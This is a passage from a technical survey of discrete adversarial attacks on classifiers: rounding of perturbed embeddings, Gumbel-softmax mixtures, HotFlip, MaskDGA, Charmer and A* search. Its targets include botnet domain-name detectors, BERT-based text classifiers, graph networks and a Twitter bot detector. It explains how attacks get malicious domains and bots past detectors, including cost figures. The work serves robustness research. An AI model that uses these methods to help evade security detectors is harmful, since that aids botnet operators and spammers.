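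The study combines both length rules with three measures of distance: $L_2$, $L_\infty$ and cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors. The choice of measure can determine whether an attack survives rounding. In the toy alphabet from the start of the report, a = (0.2, 0.9), b = (0.3, −0.4) and c = (−0.8, 0.1), the attacker moved "b" to (0.3, 0.1). Both $L_2$ and $L_\infty$ rounding return "b". Cosine rounding returns "a", because the shifted vector makes a smaller angle with "a" even though it is closer to "b". If all embeddings had the same length, $L_2$ and cosine rounding would always agree. Drichel and colleagues got different results from the two, so their embeddings evidently differ in length.

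$L_\infty$ rounding also has a weakness, because it uses only the largest coordinate difference. In the worked example, PGD with a budget of 1 ended at (1, 1). That point is at an $L_\infty$ distance of exactly 1 from all three symbols, so there is no single nearest symbol to round to.

Three distances and two length rules make six rounding schemes. Combined with the five attacks on embeddings, they give 30 of the study's 32 attacks. The other two, HotFlip and a white-box version of MaskDGA (an earlier character-swapping attack on domain-name classifiers), work directly on strings and need no rounding.

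### Rounding sentences

Unlike a domain name, a sentence usually has to stay readable after an attack. In *Elephant in the Room*, Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2020) tested several attacks on classifiers of restaurant and film reviews. Two of them move every word embedding along the gradient or its signs, then take the nearest words. A language model assigned the results low probabilities, which suggests that they were mostly word salad. Quality fell sharply when the researchers tuned these attacks to lower accuracy on the restaurant reviews from about 90% to about 80%. The half-distance argument may explain this drop, since a small step leaves most words unchanged, while a somewhat larger one can cross the border at many positions at once.

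Another attack in the same comparison also rounds perturbed embeddings to the nearest words, but treats these words only as candidates. It swaps them in one at a time, starting at the most vulnerable positions, and checks the classifier's label after each swap. This avoids needless changes, but rounding still gives only one candidate per position.

Rounding can also ignore distance and use only direction. *Greedy Attack and Gumbel Attack* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2018) describes a method that picks the word whose offset from the original word best matches the signs of the gradient. The gradient's size doesn't matter, so the attack can't fail because the step is too short. But even the best match may be poor, and the chosen word may be so far away that the gradient is no longer a good guide to its effect. Yang and colleagues rate the method's success as low.

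### Mixtures of symbols

Other attacks keep the search close to real strings throughout. The attacker can relax each symbol's one-hot vector to any non-negative weights $\pi_{i1}, \pi_{i2}, \dots$ that sum to 1, and then give the network the weighted average of the embeddings,

$$e_i=\sum_j \pi_{ij} W_j .$$

If one weight is 1, the weighted average of the symbol embeddings is the embedding of a real symbol. Otherwise it is a mixture, and the weights can be used as probabilities to draw a symbol at random.

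In the worked example, the possible mixtures fill the triangle with corners "a", "b" and "c". PGD's end point of (1, 1) lies outside the triangle, so no mixture can produce it. The Carlini-Wagner end point of (0.305, 0.244) lies inside and is a mixture of about 57% "a", 30% "b" and 12% "c". Rounding returns "a", which does not fool the classifier. A random draw with the mixture's weights returns "b" or "c" 43% of the time, and either one fools the classifier. With ten draws, the attacker has a 99.6% chance of at least one success.

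Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, built a full attack on this idea. It has a table $\Theta$ with one number for every position and every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns each row into probabilities. During the search, it adds random noise $g_{ij}$ from a Gumbel distribution:

$$\tilde\pi_{ij}=\frac{\exp\big((\Theta_{ij}+g_{ij})/T\big)}{\sum_k \exp\big((\Theta_{ik}+g_{ik})/T\big)} .$$

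As the temperature $T$ approaches zero, the output of the Gumbel-softmax approaches a one-hot vector drawn from the distribution that $\Theta$ defines. At higher temperatures the output is a smoother mixture. The noise doesn't depend on $\Theta$, so the loss has a gradient with respect to $\Theta$, and an ordinary optimiser can lower the attack's objective.

The main part of that objective is the Carlini-Wagner loss on logits, with a confidence parameter of 3, 5 or 10. Two further terms penalise unlikely sentences and changes in meaning. Guo and colleagues ran the search for 100 steps with ten noisy mixtures per step, then drew up to 100 real strings, stopping at the first one the model misclassified. The attack reduced a news classifier's accuracy from 95.1% to 2.5%.

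Guo and colleagues initially set every number in $\Theta$ to zero except the original token's, which they set to 12 or 15. With a vocabulary of 30,522 tokens, this gives the original token a probability of 84% or 99%. A higher probability makes the mixture more like a real string but weakens the gradient. For a token with probability $p$, the derivative of $p$ with respect to that token's number in $\Theta$ is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.13 at 84% and 0.009 at 99%.

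The penalties in this approach discourage large changes but don't forbid them, so the attacker can't fix the number of edits in advance. The approach also requires a language model with the same vocabulary as the target. Its table holds about three million numbers for a text of 100 tokens, even though most successful attacks change only a few tokens. The drawn tokens may also change when they are converted to text and split again. If the attack picks "jui-" and "cy", the text reads "juicy", which the model's software may split into "juic-" and "y". Guo and colleagues found such errors in about 2% of tokens, and their reported success accounts for them because they computed their results after splitting the text again.

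The optimiser is a separate choice. *Knowing When to Stop* (2019) had already run PGD on Gumbel-softmax mixtures and drawn the final string at random. Yang and colleagues used mixtures to train a separate network that proposes changes for any input, which avoids a new search each time. Their greedy alternative tests each word and then each replacement on the classifier. With five changes and 500 candidate words, this takes roughly 2,800 runs of the classifier for a film review of average length. The trained network takes far fewer runs, but it needs a suitable training dataset and succeeds less often.

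### Probabilities for edges and edits

Graphs suit relaxation well. A graph consists of nodes, such as the users of a social network, and edges that join them. Each pair of nodes either has an edge or doesn't, so the alphabet has two symbols, and an attack can only add or delete edges. *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks* (2019) introduced a PGD attack that does this, using either a cross-entropy or a Carlini-Wagner loss. *Minimum Topology Attacks for Graph Neural Networks* (2024) describes the usual relaxation, which replaces each yes-or-no flip with a number between 0 and 1.

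*Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers* (Foth, Gosch and colleagues, 2024) treats this number as the probability of flipping the edge. The probabilities may add up to at most the permitted number of flips. PGD changes them to raise the loss, and if a step breaks the limit, the projection subtracts the same amount from every probability and sets any negative ones to zero. With a budget of one flip, for example, (0.9, 0.8, 0.2) becomes (0.55, 0.45, 0). At the end, the attacker draws a real graph using these probabilities.

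The budget now holds only on average. If 100 edges each have a 10% chance of flipping, the expected number of flips is ten, but about 42% of draws contain more than ten. An attacker with a strict limit has to discard those and draw again.

The classifier must also accept fractions of an edge, and some graph networks don't. One that Foth and colleagues attacked looks up a learned vector for each node based on its number of neighbours, and has no vector for 2.3 neighbours. They replaced the lookup with a weighted average, here 70% of the vector for two neighbours and 30% of the vector for three. In general, they require a modified network to match the original on every real graph, change continuously between real graphs, and not be much slower to run. The first requirement matters most for the result, because the attacker's final graph goes to the original network.

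*TextGrad* (Hou, Jia and colleagues, 2022) applies a similar method to sentences. It uses one set of probabilities for which positions to change and another for which replacement to use at each position. A language model suggests a fixed list of 50 candidate replacements for each position. At every step, the attack draws 20 real strings from these probabilities, computes the gradient at each, and uses the average to update the probabilities. The classifier therefore processes only real strings, even during the search.

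Repeated sampling makes a large difference. In Hou and colleagues' tests without random restarts, the attack succeeded on 90.3% of film-review sentences with sampling and 78.3% without it. On the four other tasks, removing sampling lowered the success rate by 6 to 15 percentage points. The full attack took an average of 3.7 seconds per sentence, compared with 11.4 for Guo and colleagues' method, and succeeded more often on the film reviews (93.5% compared with 85.7%).

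TextGrad can only use replacements on its lists. Hou and colleagues also removed antonyms, word pieces and very common words, and allowed changes only to nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. These filters were meant to preserve meaning but often failed. When four people read 100 of the successful adversarial film reviews, they agreed with the original label only 43.5% of the time on average. In many of the other cases, the attack had probably changed the sentence's meaning, which would make the classifier's new answer correct.

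Neither text attack can insert or delete tokens, which is a serious limit for domain names because their length can vary. An attacker could add padding to the mixture as another symbol, but a random draw could then put padding in the middle of a name, and the attacker would again need a rule for the length. None of the 32 attacks in the domain-name study uses mixtures, so it remains open whether sampling would do better there than rounding combined with a brute-force search over lengths.

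## HotFlip and the search over real strings

HotFlip replaces one symbol at a time, so every step produces a real string that needs no rounding. At each step it uses the gradient to estimate how much every possible replacement would raise the loss. It makes the replacement with the highest estimate, then recomputes the gradient at the new string.

### The estimated gain from a swap

Suppose position $i$ holds the symbol $a$, and let $g_i$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding there. Replacing $a$ with $b$ moves the embedding from $W_a$ to $W_b$. If the loss were a linear function of the embedding, it would change by

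$$\Delta_i(a\to b)=g_i\cdot(W_b-W_a)=\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i^{(b)}}-\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i^{(a)}}.$$

*HotFlip* uses the second form. It comes from the one-hot vector, where replacing $a$ with $b$ changes the entry for $a$ from 1 to 0 and the entry for $b$ from 0 to 1.

One forward pass runs the network on the string, and one backward pass computes the gradient $g_i$ for every position. A single matrix multiplication then gives the estimates for all possible swaps. The attacker can easily enforce validity rules by removing forbidden swaps before choosing the best one.

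In the three-symbol example from the previous section, the embeddings are a = (0, 0), b = (1, 0) and c = (0, 2), and the classifier labels an input benign if the score $x_1+0.8x_2$ is above 0.5. The attacker wants to raise this score. Its gradient is (1, 0.8) everywhere, so the estimated gain from replacing "a" is 1 with "b" and 1.6 with "c". HotFlip therefore picks "c" and fools the classifier. Both estimates are exact because the score is linear.

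### Insertions, deletions and beam search

An insertion pushes the later characters of a word one place to the right, so *HotFlip* treats it as a series of swaps. For example, inserting "h" into "cat" changes the padded word `cat~~` to `chat~`. The second position changes from "a" to "h", the third from "t" to "a", and the fourth from padding to "t". The estimated gain is the sum of the gains from the three swaps. A deletion works the same way, with the later characters moving to the left.

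A chain of $N$ swaps moves farther in one-hot space than a single swap, so *HotFlip* divides each estimate by the length of the move, $\sqrt{2N}$, to make the operations comparable. The estimate is probably rougher for chains, because it adds up the effects of the separate swaps and leaves out how they interact. In an experiment on news articles, the attack used a plain swap about 80% of the time and used deletions twice as often as insertions.

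One change is often not enough, and the best first change need not belong to the best pair. HotFlip therefore uses beam search, which keeps several partial solutions at once. With a beam of ten, the attacker estimates all single changes to the original string and keeps the ten best results. The attacker then computes the gradient at each of those ten strings, estimates all the possible next changes, and again keeps the ten best sequences. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the strings after the first and second changes, a sequence of three changes has the score

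$$\Delta(c_1\text{ at }x_0)+\Delta(c_2\text{ at }x_1)+\Delta(c_3\text{ at }x_2).$$

With a beam of width $b$ and $r$ swaps, the search takes about $br$ forward passes and as many backward passes. Scoring every swap exactly would take about $brL|V|$ forward passes for a string of $L$ positions and an alphabet of $|V|$ symbols. For a domain name of 20 characters, an alphabet of 38 symbols, a beam of width ten and five swaps, HotFlip takes about 50 forward and 50 backward passes, while exact scoring takes 38,000 forward passes. A backward pass usually takes as long as one or two forward passes, so using the gradient makes the search roughly 250 to 400 times faster.

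A beam of one gives a greedy search, which takes even less computation. On the news classifier, it did worse than a beam of ten, especially when the attack had to make the classifier confident in its mistake.

### When the estimate is wrong

The estimate assumes that the loss keeps its slope all the way to the new symbol. Suppose we subtract $0.4x_2^2$ from the score in the three-symbol example. At "a", where $x_2=0$, the new term has no slope, so the gradient is still (1, 0.8) and HotFlip still picks "c". But the true score of "c" is now $1.6-0.4\times 4=0$, so the classifier catches it. The true score of "b" is still 1, so switching to "b" would have worked.

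The attacker can find this out by running the classifier on the top few candidates. With a beam of ten and five swaps, checking ten candidates for each string in the beam adds about 500 forward passes, still far fewer than 38,000. Some of this checking requires no extra passes, because HotFlip already has to run the network on each string it keeps before it can compute the next gradient, and that run also gives the string's true loss. The score above doesn't use this loss and remains a sum of estimates.

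Lei, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification*, give two reasons to distrust the estimate on text. The embeddings of synonyms may be quite far apart, and common network components such as ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, put kinks in the loss. Their attack uses the gradient only to choose which words to change. It picks the five words whose embeddings have the largest gradients, tries combinations of replacements, and keeps the one that the classifier itself scores best.

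They compared this attack with two others on a convolutional text classifier, using the same candidate replacements and allowing changes to 20% of the words. The table shows the success rates.

| Task | Gradient alone | Exact scoring, one word at a time | Gradient for positions, exact scoring for words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake-news detection | 12.8% | 28.4% | 45.4% |
| Spam filtering | 3.4% | 24.9% | 45.3% |
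| Yelp reviews | 9.1% | 45.0% | 55.9% |

The combined attack took about a quarter of the time of exact scoring, and less than twice as long as the gradient alone. It beat exact scoring, probably because it can change several words together, which helps when no single change does much. The gradient-only attack was an earlier method without HotFlip's beam search, so its low success rates make HotFlip look weaker than it is. Even so, the gap is large enough that checking candidates seems well worth the extra time.

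### How rounding and HotFlip are related

HotFlip and the rounding attacks look quite different, but for a single gradient step they differ only in one term. Suppose an attacker starts at $W_a$, takes one step of size $t$ along the gradient $g$, and rounds to the nearest symbol in $L_2$. The squared distance from the end point to a symbol $c$ is

$$\|W_a+tg-W_c\|_2^2=\|W_c-W_a\|_2^2-2t\,g\cdot(W_c-W_a)+t^2\|g\|_2^2.$$

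The last term is the same for every symbol. Rounding therefore picks the symbol that maximises

$$2t\,\Delta(a\to c)-\|W_c-W_a\|_2^2,$$

which is $2t$ times HotFlip's estimated gain minus the squared distance to the new symbol. As $t$ grows, the distance matters less and less, and rounding ends up with HotFlip's choice.

In the three-symbol example, this quantity is 0 for "a", $2t-1$ for "b" and $3.2t-4$ for "c". Rounding returns "a" if $t$ is below 0.5, "b" if it is between 0.5 and 2.5, and "c" if it is above 2.5. A small step therefore leaves the symbol unchanged, as in the half-distance argument, while a large one gives the same symbol as HotFlip.

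On the curved version of the classifier, a medium step is best, because it leads to "b". This is more than luck. If the gradient changes by at most $M$ per unit of distance, the true gain from a swap is at least

$$\Delta(a\to c)-\frac{M}{2}\|W_c-W_a\|_2^2.$$

When the step size $t$ is $1/M$, rounding picks the symbol with the best guaranteed gain. In the curved example, $M$ is 0.8, so $t$ is 1.25. The guaranteed gain is 0.6 for "b" and 0 for "c", so rounding correctly picks "b". The distance term thus protects against curvature, which HotFlip's estimate leaves out. For a real network, however, the attacker doesn't know $M$, and there may be no finite $M$ if the network has kinks. Checking a few candidates with forward passes is simpler.

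The equivalence is exact only for one step. PGD takes dozens of steps and computes most of its gradients at vectors that don't correspond to any symbol, while HotFlip computes all of its gradients at real strings. Rounding also applies to every position at once, so after a single very large step, a 20-character string changes wherever some swap has a positive estimated gain, even though each estimate assumes that the other characters stay the same.

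### MaskDGA

MaskDGA, the other attack on strings in the domain-name study, also changes many positions after one gradient computation, but no more than half the string. Sidi, Nadler and Shabtai (2019) designed it for botnet operators who cannot see the detector. The operator trains a substitute network on public lists of domain names and attacks that instead.

For each malicious name, the attack runs one forward and one backward pass, using a loss computed for the benign class. This produces a saliency map, a table of gradients with an entry for every symbol at every position. The attack finds the highest entry at each position and uses the median of these values as a threshold. At every position whose highest entry is above the threshold, it writes in the symbol with that entry. In one of Sidi and colleagues' examples, `abfmfid` became `poqhfid`.

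Unlike HotFlip, MaskDGA doesn't subtract the entry of the current symbol. This doesn't affect which symbol ranks highest within a position, but it can change how positions rank against each other. Suppose that at one position the current symbol has an entry of 0.9 and the best symbol has 1.0, while at another the values are 0 and 0.8. MaskDGA ranks the first position higher, although the estimated gain there is only 0.1, compared with 0.8 at the second. MaskDGA also never checks whether the finished name fools the substitute.

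Sidi and colleagues replaced half of the characters so that the new names would stay long and mostly unreadable, and few would be duplicates. Many of the new names contain underscores, which were common in the benign data and absent from the malicious names. Names with underscores would be invalid in the domain-name study.

Drichel and colleagues applied the same swap directly to the detector under attack and called this version MaskDGA-WB, for "white-box". It moved a name by an average of 6.5 in $L_2$, compared with 6.1 for five HotFlip swaps. Both attacks got more than 99% of malicious names past the undefended detector. Drichel and colleagues included HotFlip to represent beam search, which an earlier comparison of search methods for text had found to be among the most effective.

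### What theory guarantees

None of these searches is certain to find the best string. Lei and colleagues prove that choosing the best set of replacements under a limit on their number is NP-hard, even for some convex classifiers, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly. They show that a fast general solution would also solve the subset-sum problem, which asks whether some of the numbers on a list add up to a given total.

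The problem becomes easy if HotFlip's linear estimate replaces the true output. Each position then has its own best gain, and the gains add up, so the attacker changes the positions with the largest gains. These changes are optimal for the estimate, but how well they work on the true output depends on the estimate's accuracy.

A guarantee for the true output requires diminishing returns. Let $f(S)$ be the highest output for the target class that the attacker can reach by changing only positions in the set $S$. The function $f$ is submodular if adding a position never helps a larger set more than a smaller one:

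$$f(X\cup\{i\})-f(X)\ \ge\ f(Y\cup\{i\})-f(Y)\qquad\text{whenever }X\subseteq Y\text{ and }i\notin Y.$$

If $f$ is submodular, a greedy search that adds the position with the largest gain at each step achieves at least $1-1/e$, or about 63%, of the largest possible gain. That may not be enough to fool the classifier. If the best five changes would raise the output by 10, the greedy search is only guaranteed to raise it by 6.3, which falls short if crossing the decision boundary takes an increase of 8.

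Lei and colleagues prove submodularity for two kinds of simplified network:

- A convolutional network that looks at separate windows of words. The windows may not overlap, the weights of the final layer may not be negative, and the attacker may use only replacements that do not lower the response of any filter.
- A recurrent network, which reads the text one word at a time, with a single number as its memory. Its recurrent and output weights must be positive, and its activation function must be non-decreasing and concave.

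Practical networks rarely meet these conditions. The detector in the domain-name study, a deep residual network, is neither kind. Diminishing returns also fail whenever two changes work only as a pair, because the second then adds more after the first. The bound assumes that the greedy search compares true outputs, so it doesn't cover a search that relies on HotFlip's estimates. The bound helps explain why greedy attacks can work well, but it gives little indication of how close any particular attack comes to the best result.

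### The cheapest successful change

Some attackers care more about minimizing cost than about maximizing the classifier's loss. *Evading Classifiers in Discrete Domains with Provable Optimality Guarantees* (Kulynych, Hayes and colleagues, 2018) represents the attacker's options as a transformation graph, in which each node is a valid input and each edge is a permitted change with a cost. The attacker looks for the path with the lowest total cost from the original input to one that the classifier gets wrong. Because the graph contains only valid inputs, the search can't return an invalid one.

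Searching every path in order of cost finds the lowest-cost adversarial example but quickly becomes impractical. A* search, a standard method for finding shortest paths, reduces the work by ranking each input by the cost so far plus an estimate of the remaining cost. As long as the estimate never exceeds the true remaining cost, A* is sure to find the lowest-cost adversarial example.

Kulynych and colleagues get this bound from the continuous problem. Real inputs are a subset of all vectors, so if each edge's weight equals the distance it covers, the total weight of any path across the decision boundary is at least the straight-line distance to the boundary. For a linear score $f(x)=w\cdot x+b$ with the boundary at 0, the $L_2$ distance is $|f(x)|/\|w\|_2$. In the original three-symbol example, this distance is 0.39, while the shortest real swap, to "b", covers a distance of 1. The Carlini-Wagner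 attack also searches for the shortest distance to the boundary, but on a neural network it may return a longer one, so its result isn't a safe lower bound.

They tested the method on a linear detector of automated Twitter accounts. For each of the 41 test accounts that the detector classified as bots, A* found the smallest modification that evaded detection. These modifications averaged 2.2 changes, such as moving the number of replies up or down by one of 20 levels. Making the detector at least 75% confident that the account was human took an average of 3.9 changes. The size of the smallest modification was up to 26 times the continuous distance, and up to 486 times in the high-confidence attack. For inputs like these, a robustness measure based on continuous distance can make a classifier look far weaker than it is.

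Simpler searches did almost as well. Hill climbing, which keeps only the best option at each step, found the minimum-cost disguise in every case, but in the high-confidence attack its results had up to 1.2 times the minimum cost. A random search sometimes reached 11 times the minimum. HotFlip fits the same framework as a search that keeps a fixed number of candidates and ranks them by the gradient. The result is encouraging for greedy methods, but the detector was linear and evading it took only a few changes. For deep networks, a valid lower bound takes a lot of computation.

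Edge costs can also be in dollars. Kulynych and colleagues used market rates of about $2 for a ghost-written tweet or reply and $0.025 for a like or retweet, and allowed the attacker only to add activity. The attacker could then disguise 70% of the bots, at an average minimum cost of $35.70.

### Charmer

HotFlip needs a gradient for every character, which most language models don't provide because they take tokens as input. A single typo can split a word into quite different tokens. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (Abad Rocamora, Wu et al., 2024) presents Charmer, an attack that uses no gradients and scores its candidates exactly.

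Charmer also handles insertions and deletions more neatly than HotFlip. It first puts an empty symbol before, between and after the characters, so that "cat" becomes `_c_a_t_`. Each single-character edit is then one replacement. Replacing the second empty symbol with "h" gives "chat", and replacing "c" with an empty symbol gives "at". The attack then removes the remaining empty symbols.

A string of length $n$ has $2n+1$ places in this expanded form. For 20 characters and an alphabet of 37, each place has 38 options including the empty symbol, so a single edit has 1,558 candidates. The number grows exponentially with the number of edits, so Charmer makes one edit at a time and tries only some of the places. To choose them, it puts a test character, normally a space, in each place in turn and measures how much the loss changes. It then tries every character in the most sensitive places and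 keeps the string with the highest loss. With three places, one edit takes up to 155 forward passes, 41 for the test and 114 for the candidates. Charmer repeats the test after every edit because an edit can change how sensitive the other places are.

Charmer uses the logit-difference loss from the Carlini-Wagner attack and stops at the first string that the model misclassifies. On a BERT-based news classifier, it succeeded on 98.5% of texts, with an average of 3.7 edits and 8.7 seconds per text. An older attack by Pruthi and colleagues, which searches for the best character change without first narrowing down the places to edit, succeeded on 90.0% with 6.3 edits and took 49.5 seconds. Narrowing down the places first evidently saves a lot of time, and it can be done without a gradient.

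### Are gradient-chosen changes better than random ones?

The clearest recent test is in *P(Yes)* (Stambler, October 2026), which uses language models to solve logic puzzles and fill in short forms rather than to carry out an attack. Each task has several blanks, each with a fixed list of options. The model gives the probability that a completed answer is right, and a search changes the answer to raise this probability. One version of the search uses gradients to choose the next changes, as HotFlip does, and checks each change with a forward pass.

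Stambler compared this version with random changes on two models and two sets of tasks, with eight rounds of four changes each. The gradient version did better in two of the four cases and worse in two. Of 128 puzzles, the larger model solved 10 with the gradient and 7 with random changes, while the smaller model solved 7 with the gradient and 11 with random changes. On the 68 forms, the larger model scored 53 with the gradient and 54 with random changes, and the smaller model scored 19 and 17. The gradient version took 2.1 to 4.0 times as long. Each figure comes from a single run, so differences this small could easily be chance.

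The gradient may have helped so little because, at the starting answers, it pointed towards the correct option for only 41% to 57% of the blanks, depending on the model and the tasks. Stambler also tried climbing the gradient on mixtures of options and then rounding to complete answers. The best search over real answers, which didn't use gradients, beat an annealed version of this method in all four cases without checking more answers.

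These results only partly apply to attacks. Stambler counted correct answers, and an answer that the model rates more highly can still be wrong, whereas an attacker only needs to change the model's output. There were also far fewer changes to choose from. A form has at most four blanks with ten options each, which gives at most 36 possible single changes, so 32 random attempts can cover a good share of them. A 20-character domain name has 740 possible swaps if each character can become any of 37 others, and longer texts have many more.

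Using the gradient made a clear difference in attacks on domain names. Sidi and colleagues compared MaskDGA with an attack that replaced a random half of the characters with random symbols. Without an attack, four detectors missed about 2% of malicious names on average. They missed 22% after random replacement and 42.5% after MaskDGA, even though MaskDGA's gradients came from a different network. Part of this advantage probably came from MaskDGA's preference for the underscore, which random replacement seldom picks.

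## Comparative experiments on undefended classifiers

Drichel and colleagues ran PGD, Carlini-Wagner and HotFlip against the same five undefended detectors of botnet domain names. They tested each detector on about 25,000 malicious names, and the figures below are averages over all five. Detectors with other architectures, one recurrent and one convolutional, were similarly vulnerable.

### Results on domain names

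The table covers the 30 attacks that round perturbed embeddings, each run at its largest setting. Each cell gives the false-negative rate, then the mean edit distance between the original name and the new one.

| Rounding | PGD $L_\infty$ | PGD $L_2$ | Binary AutoAttack $L_\infty$ | Binary AutoAttack $L_2$ | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force, $L_2$ | 100% / 51.2 | 99.7% / 42.3 | 100% / 30.5 | 100% / 30.6 | 99.8% / 36.4 |
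| Brute force, $L_\infty$ | 100% / 45.5 | 99.9% / 42.9 | 99.96% / 43.9 | 99.96% / 44.3 | 89.5% / 29.7 |
| Brute force, cosine | 100% / 41.8 | 99.9% / 40.8 | 100% / 26.6 | 100% / 26.7 | 97.6% / 15.9 |
| Cut-off, $L_2$ | 96.6% / 12.7 | 79.7% / 10.1 | 99.2% / 12.1 | 99.2% / 12.1 | 12.3% / 0.58 |
| Cut-off, $L_\infty$ | 64.4% / 14.5 | 62.2% / 13.0 | 70.5% / 11.9 | 74.6% / 11.8 | 10.4% / 0.05 |
| Cut-off, cosine | 99.0% / 13.0 | 90.1% / 10.5 | 99.7% / 12.2 | 99.7% / 12.2 | 15.3% / 0.63 |

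HotFlip, which needs no rounding, got 94.0% of names past the detector with one swap, 99.5% with two and 99.8% with five. The white-box version of MaskDGA got 99.5% past by replacing about half of each name.

Drichel and colleagues count 19 of the 32 attacks as reaching about 100%, so the ranking among the top attacks means little. For example, HotFlip with two swaps and HotFlip with five differ by only about 80 names out of 25,000. The attacks differ much more in the cut-off rows.

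PGD makes 42 to 51 edits to reach its perfect scores under brute force. A name has at most 63 characters, so very little of the original survives. This doesn't matter to a botnet operator, but a task with a tight limit on edits would rule out these strings, and we couldn't infer from PGD's 100% how well it could do within that limit. HotFlip makes only one edit per name, so its 94.0% would still count.

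A single swap may work so well partly because of the training data. The malicious names contain almost no hyphens, while the benign names from the university contain a fair number, so a detector can learn that a hyphen means "benign". The hyphen was the most common character in the successful adversarial names.

With cut-off and $L_2$ rounding, the $L_\infty$ version of PGD got 96.6% of names past the detector and the $L_2$ version only 79.7%. The $L_2$ version's budget let it go anywhere the $L_\infty$ version could, so the difference must come from how the two attacks move. $L_2$ steps put most of their length where the gradient is large, so they probably leave more symbols too close to their starting points for rounding to change them. This fits the $L_2$ version's lower edit distance (10.1 compared with 12.7).

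The choice of rounding distance matters about as much as the choice of attack. Under cut-off, cosine rounding was the best for all five attacks and $L_\infty$ rounding the worst. Cut-off with $L_\infty$ rounding was the only combination whose success fell noticeably at very large budgets, which Drichel and colleagues treat as the sign of a bad attack. Because of this drop, the largest setting isn't the most successful one for these attacks, so the table somewhat understates their success.

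### Carlini-Wagner and the length of the name

Carlini-Wagner shows the widest gap between the two length rules. Under cut-off, it got only 10% to 15% of names past the detector, although nearly all of its vectors had fooled the detector before rounding. Rounding undid most of its changes, leaving less than one changed character per name on average, even at the highest confidence setting.

Even 10% overstates the attack's success. With $L_\infty$ rounding, the mean edit distance was 0.054. Every changed name has an edit distance of at least 1, so at most 5.4% of the names changed. Yet 10.4% got past the detector, so at least 5.0% of all names got past it unchanged, and the detector misses those without any attack. Drichel and colleagues don't report the miss rate without an attack, but by the same reasoning it lies between 5.0% and 15.8%, so Carlini-Wagner with cut-off may have achieved almost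 nothing.

With the length chosen by brute force, the same attack got 89.5% to 99.8% of names past the detector, with 16 to 36 edits. Only the rule for choosing the length had changed, so it must account for most of the improvement.

Several details suggest that much of Carlini-Wagner's success comes from padding that brute force had to turn into characters:

- In three of the five classifiers, "i" is the symbol closest to padding in $L_2$. It was also unusually common in the adversarial names, as it would be if the attack had barely touched the padding.
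- With brute force and $L_2$ rounding, Carlini-Wagner's 36.4 edits moved the embedding by 9.5 in $L_2$. Spread evenly, that is about 1.6 per edit, compared with 2.7 for one HotFlip swap. Replacing padding with its nearest neighbour would produce such short moves.
- Hardly any name in either the malicious or the university data has more than 35 characters, but many brute-force names have more than 40. The detector had almost no experience with names that long.

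A simple check would be to run length brute force on the unperturbed names. If the resulting names fooled the detector nearly as often, Carlini-Wagner would be contributing little to the attack's success. Drichel and colleagues don't report this test. The closest evidence is that brute force already works well with small budgets, and that lengthening names without using gradients also works well, as a later section describes.

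The same doubt applies to the brute-force results of PGD and binary AutoAttack, but it matters less because the $L_\infty$ versions of these attacks still got 99.0% and 99.7% of names past the detector with cosine rounding and cut-off.

### Duplicates

The attacks rank differently when Drichel and colleagues count only usable names, which must be new as well as fool the detector. With cut-off and cosine rounding, binary AutoAttack in $L_\infty$ has a slightly higher false-negative rate than PGD in $L_\infty$, but only 50.2% of its names are usable, compared with 98.9% for PGD. Across all six cut-off combinations, between 45% and 57% of binary AutoAttack's names are usable.

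Binary AutoAttack produces duplicates, probably because an unlimited budget lets many different names drift towards the same few strong vectors. Under cut-off, two outputs that agree up to the first padding symbol become the same name, even if they differ after it. Brute force usually keeps more of the string, and with it the usable share of binary AutoAttack is at least 98.8%. The share of duplicates also depends on the batch size, so an operator who needs a few hundred names would lose a smaller share than one who transforms 25,000.

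HotFlip produces more duplicates as the number of swaps grows. With one swap, 99.8% of its names were distinct, and with five, 97.6%. Drichel and colleagues don't report the share of usable names for HotFlip, but the false-negative rate and the share of distinct names nearly determine it. With two swaps, at most 0.5% of the names fail to fool the detector and 0.3% are repeats, so between 99.2% and 99.5% are usable. With five swaps, the range is 97.4% to 97.6%. Going from two swaps to five raises the false-negative rate by 0.3 points but lowers the usable share by about two points.

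### Unequal allowances

Running every attack at its largest setting is a sensible way to test whether an attacker without limits can evade the detector, and the results clearly show that one can, in many ways. They don't show which method searches best, because the methods ran under very different limits. HotFlip made at most five swaps, while PGD could rewrite all 63 positions, and brute force then gave it 57 candidates to choose from. A higher evasion rate in the table could therefore come from a better search, more freedom or a better rounding rule.

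The ranking might change under different limits on the attacks. PGD could easily do worse than HotFlip if limited to two edits, since most of its gradient steps spread changes over the whole name. HotFlip might do even better if it could choose the length freely. These experiments also don't show which attack would do best with equal computing time, which is a question for a later section.

Experiments on text usually impose a common limit on the attacks or compare them at equal strength. The experiments below date from 2020 to 2022, and their target models are outdated. They are small recurrent and convolutional networks, or language models from 2018 and 2019. The experiments are still useful for comparing search methods.

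### Rounding words and swapping words

Xu and colleagues tuned each attack until the classifier's accuracy fell to roughly the same level, then compared the quality of the texts. They didn't test PGD or Carlini-Wagner, but their two gradient attacks with rounding are similar to PGD. A third rounding attack, DeepFool, looks for a small change that crosses the decision boundary, much like Carlini-Wagner.

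The table shows the results for short restaurant reviews and a recurrent classifier whose accuracy was originally 96.8%. Word overlap is measured by the BLEU score, which is 100 for an unchanged text. TextFooler tests words on the classifier instead of using gradients, and only uses replacements with a similar meaning.

| Attack | Accuracy under attack | Word overlap with the original |
|---|---|---|
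| Signs of the gradient, then rounding | 72.7% | 2.7 |
| Gradient, then rounding | 77.8% | 4.6 |
| DeepFool, then rounding | 72.1% | 3.1 |
| Rounded words, swapped in one at a time | 75.3% | 41.2 |
| HotFlip | 75.3% | 80.0 |
| TextFooler | 73.6% | 88.5 |

The three pure rounding attacks destroyed almost the whole review to achieve about the same effect as HotFlip, which left most of it intact. Rounding is only part of the problem, because swapping in the rounded words one at a time raised the overlap to 41.2. These results resemble PGD's 42 to 51 edits on domain names, except that here the edits ruin the output.

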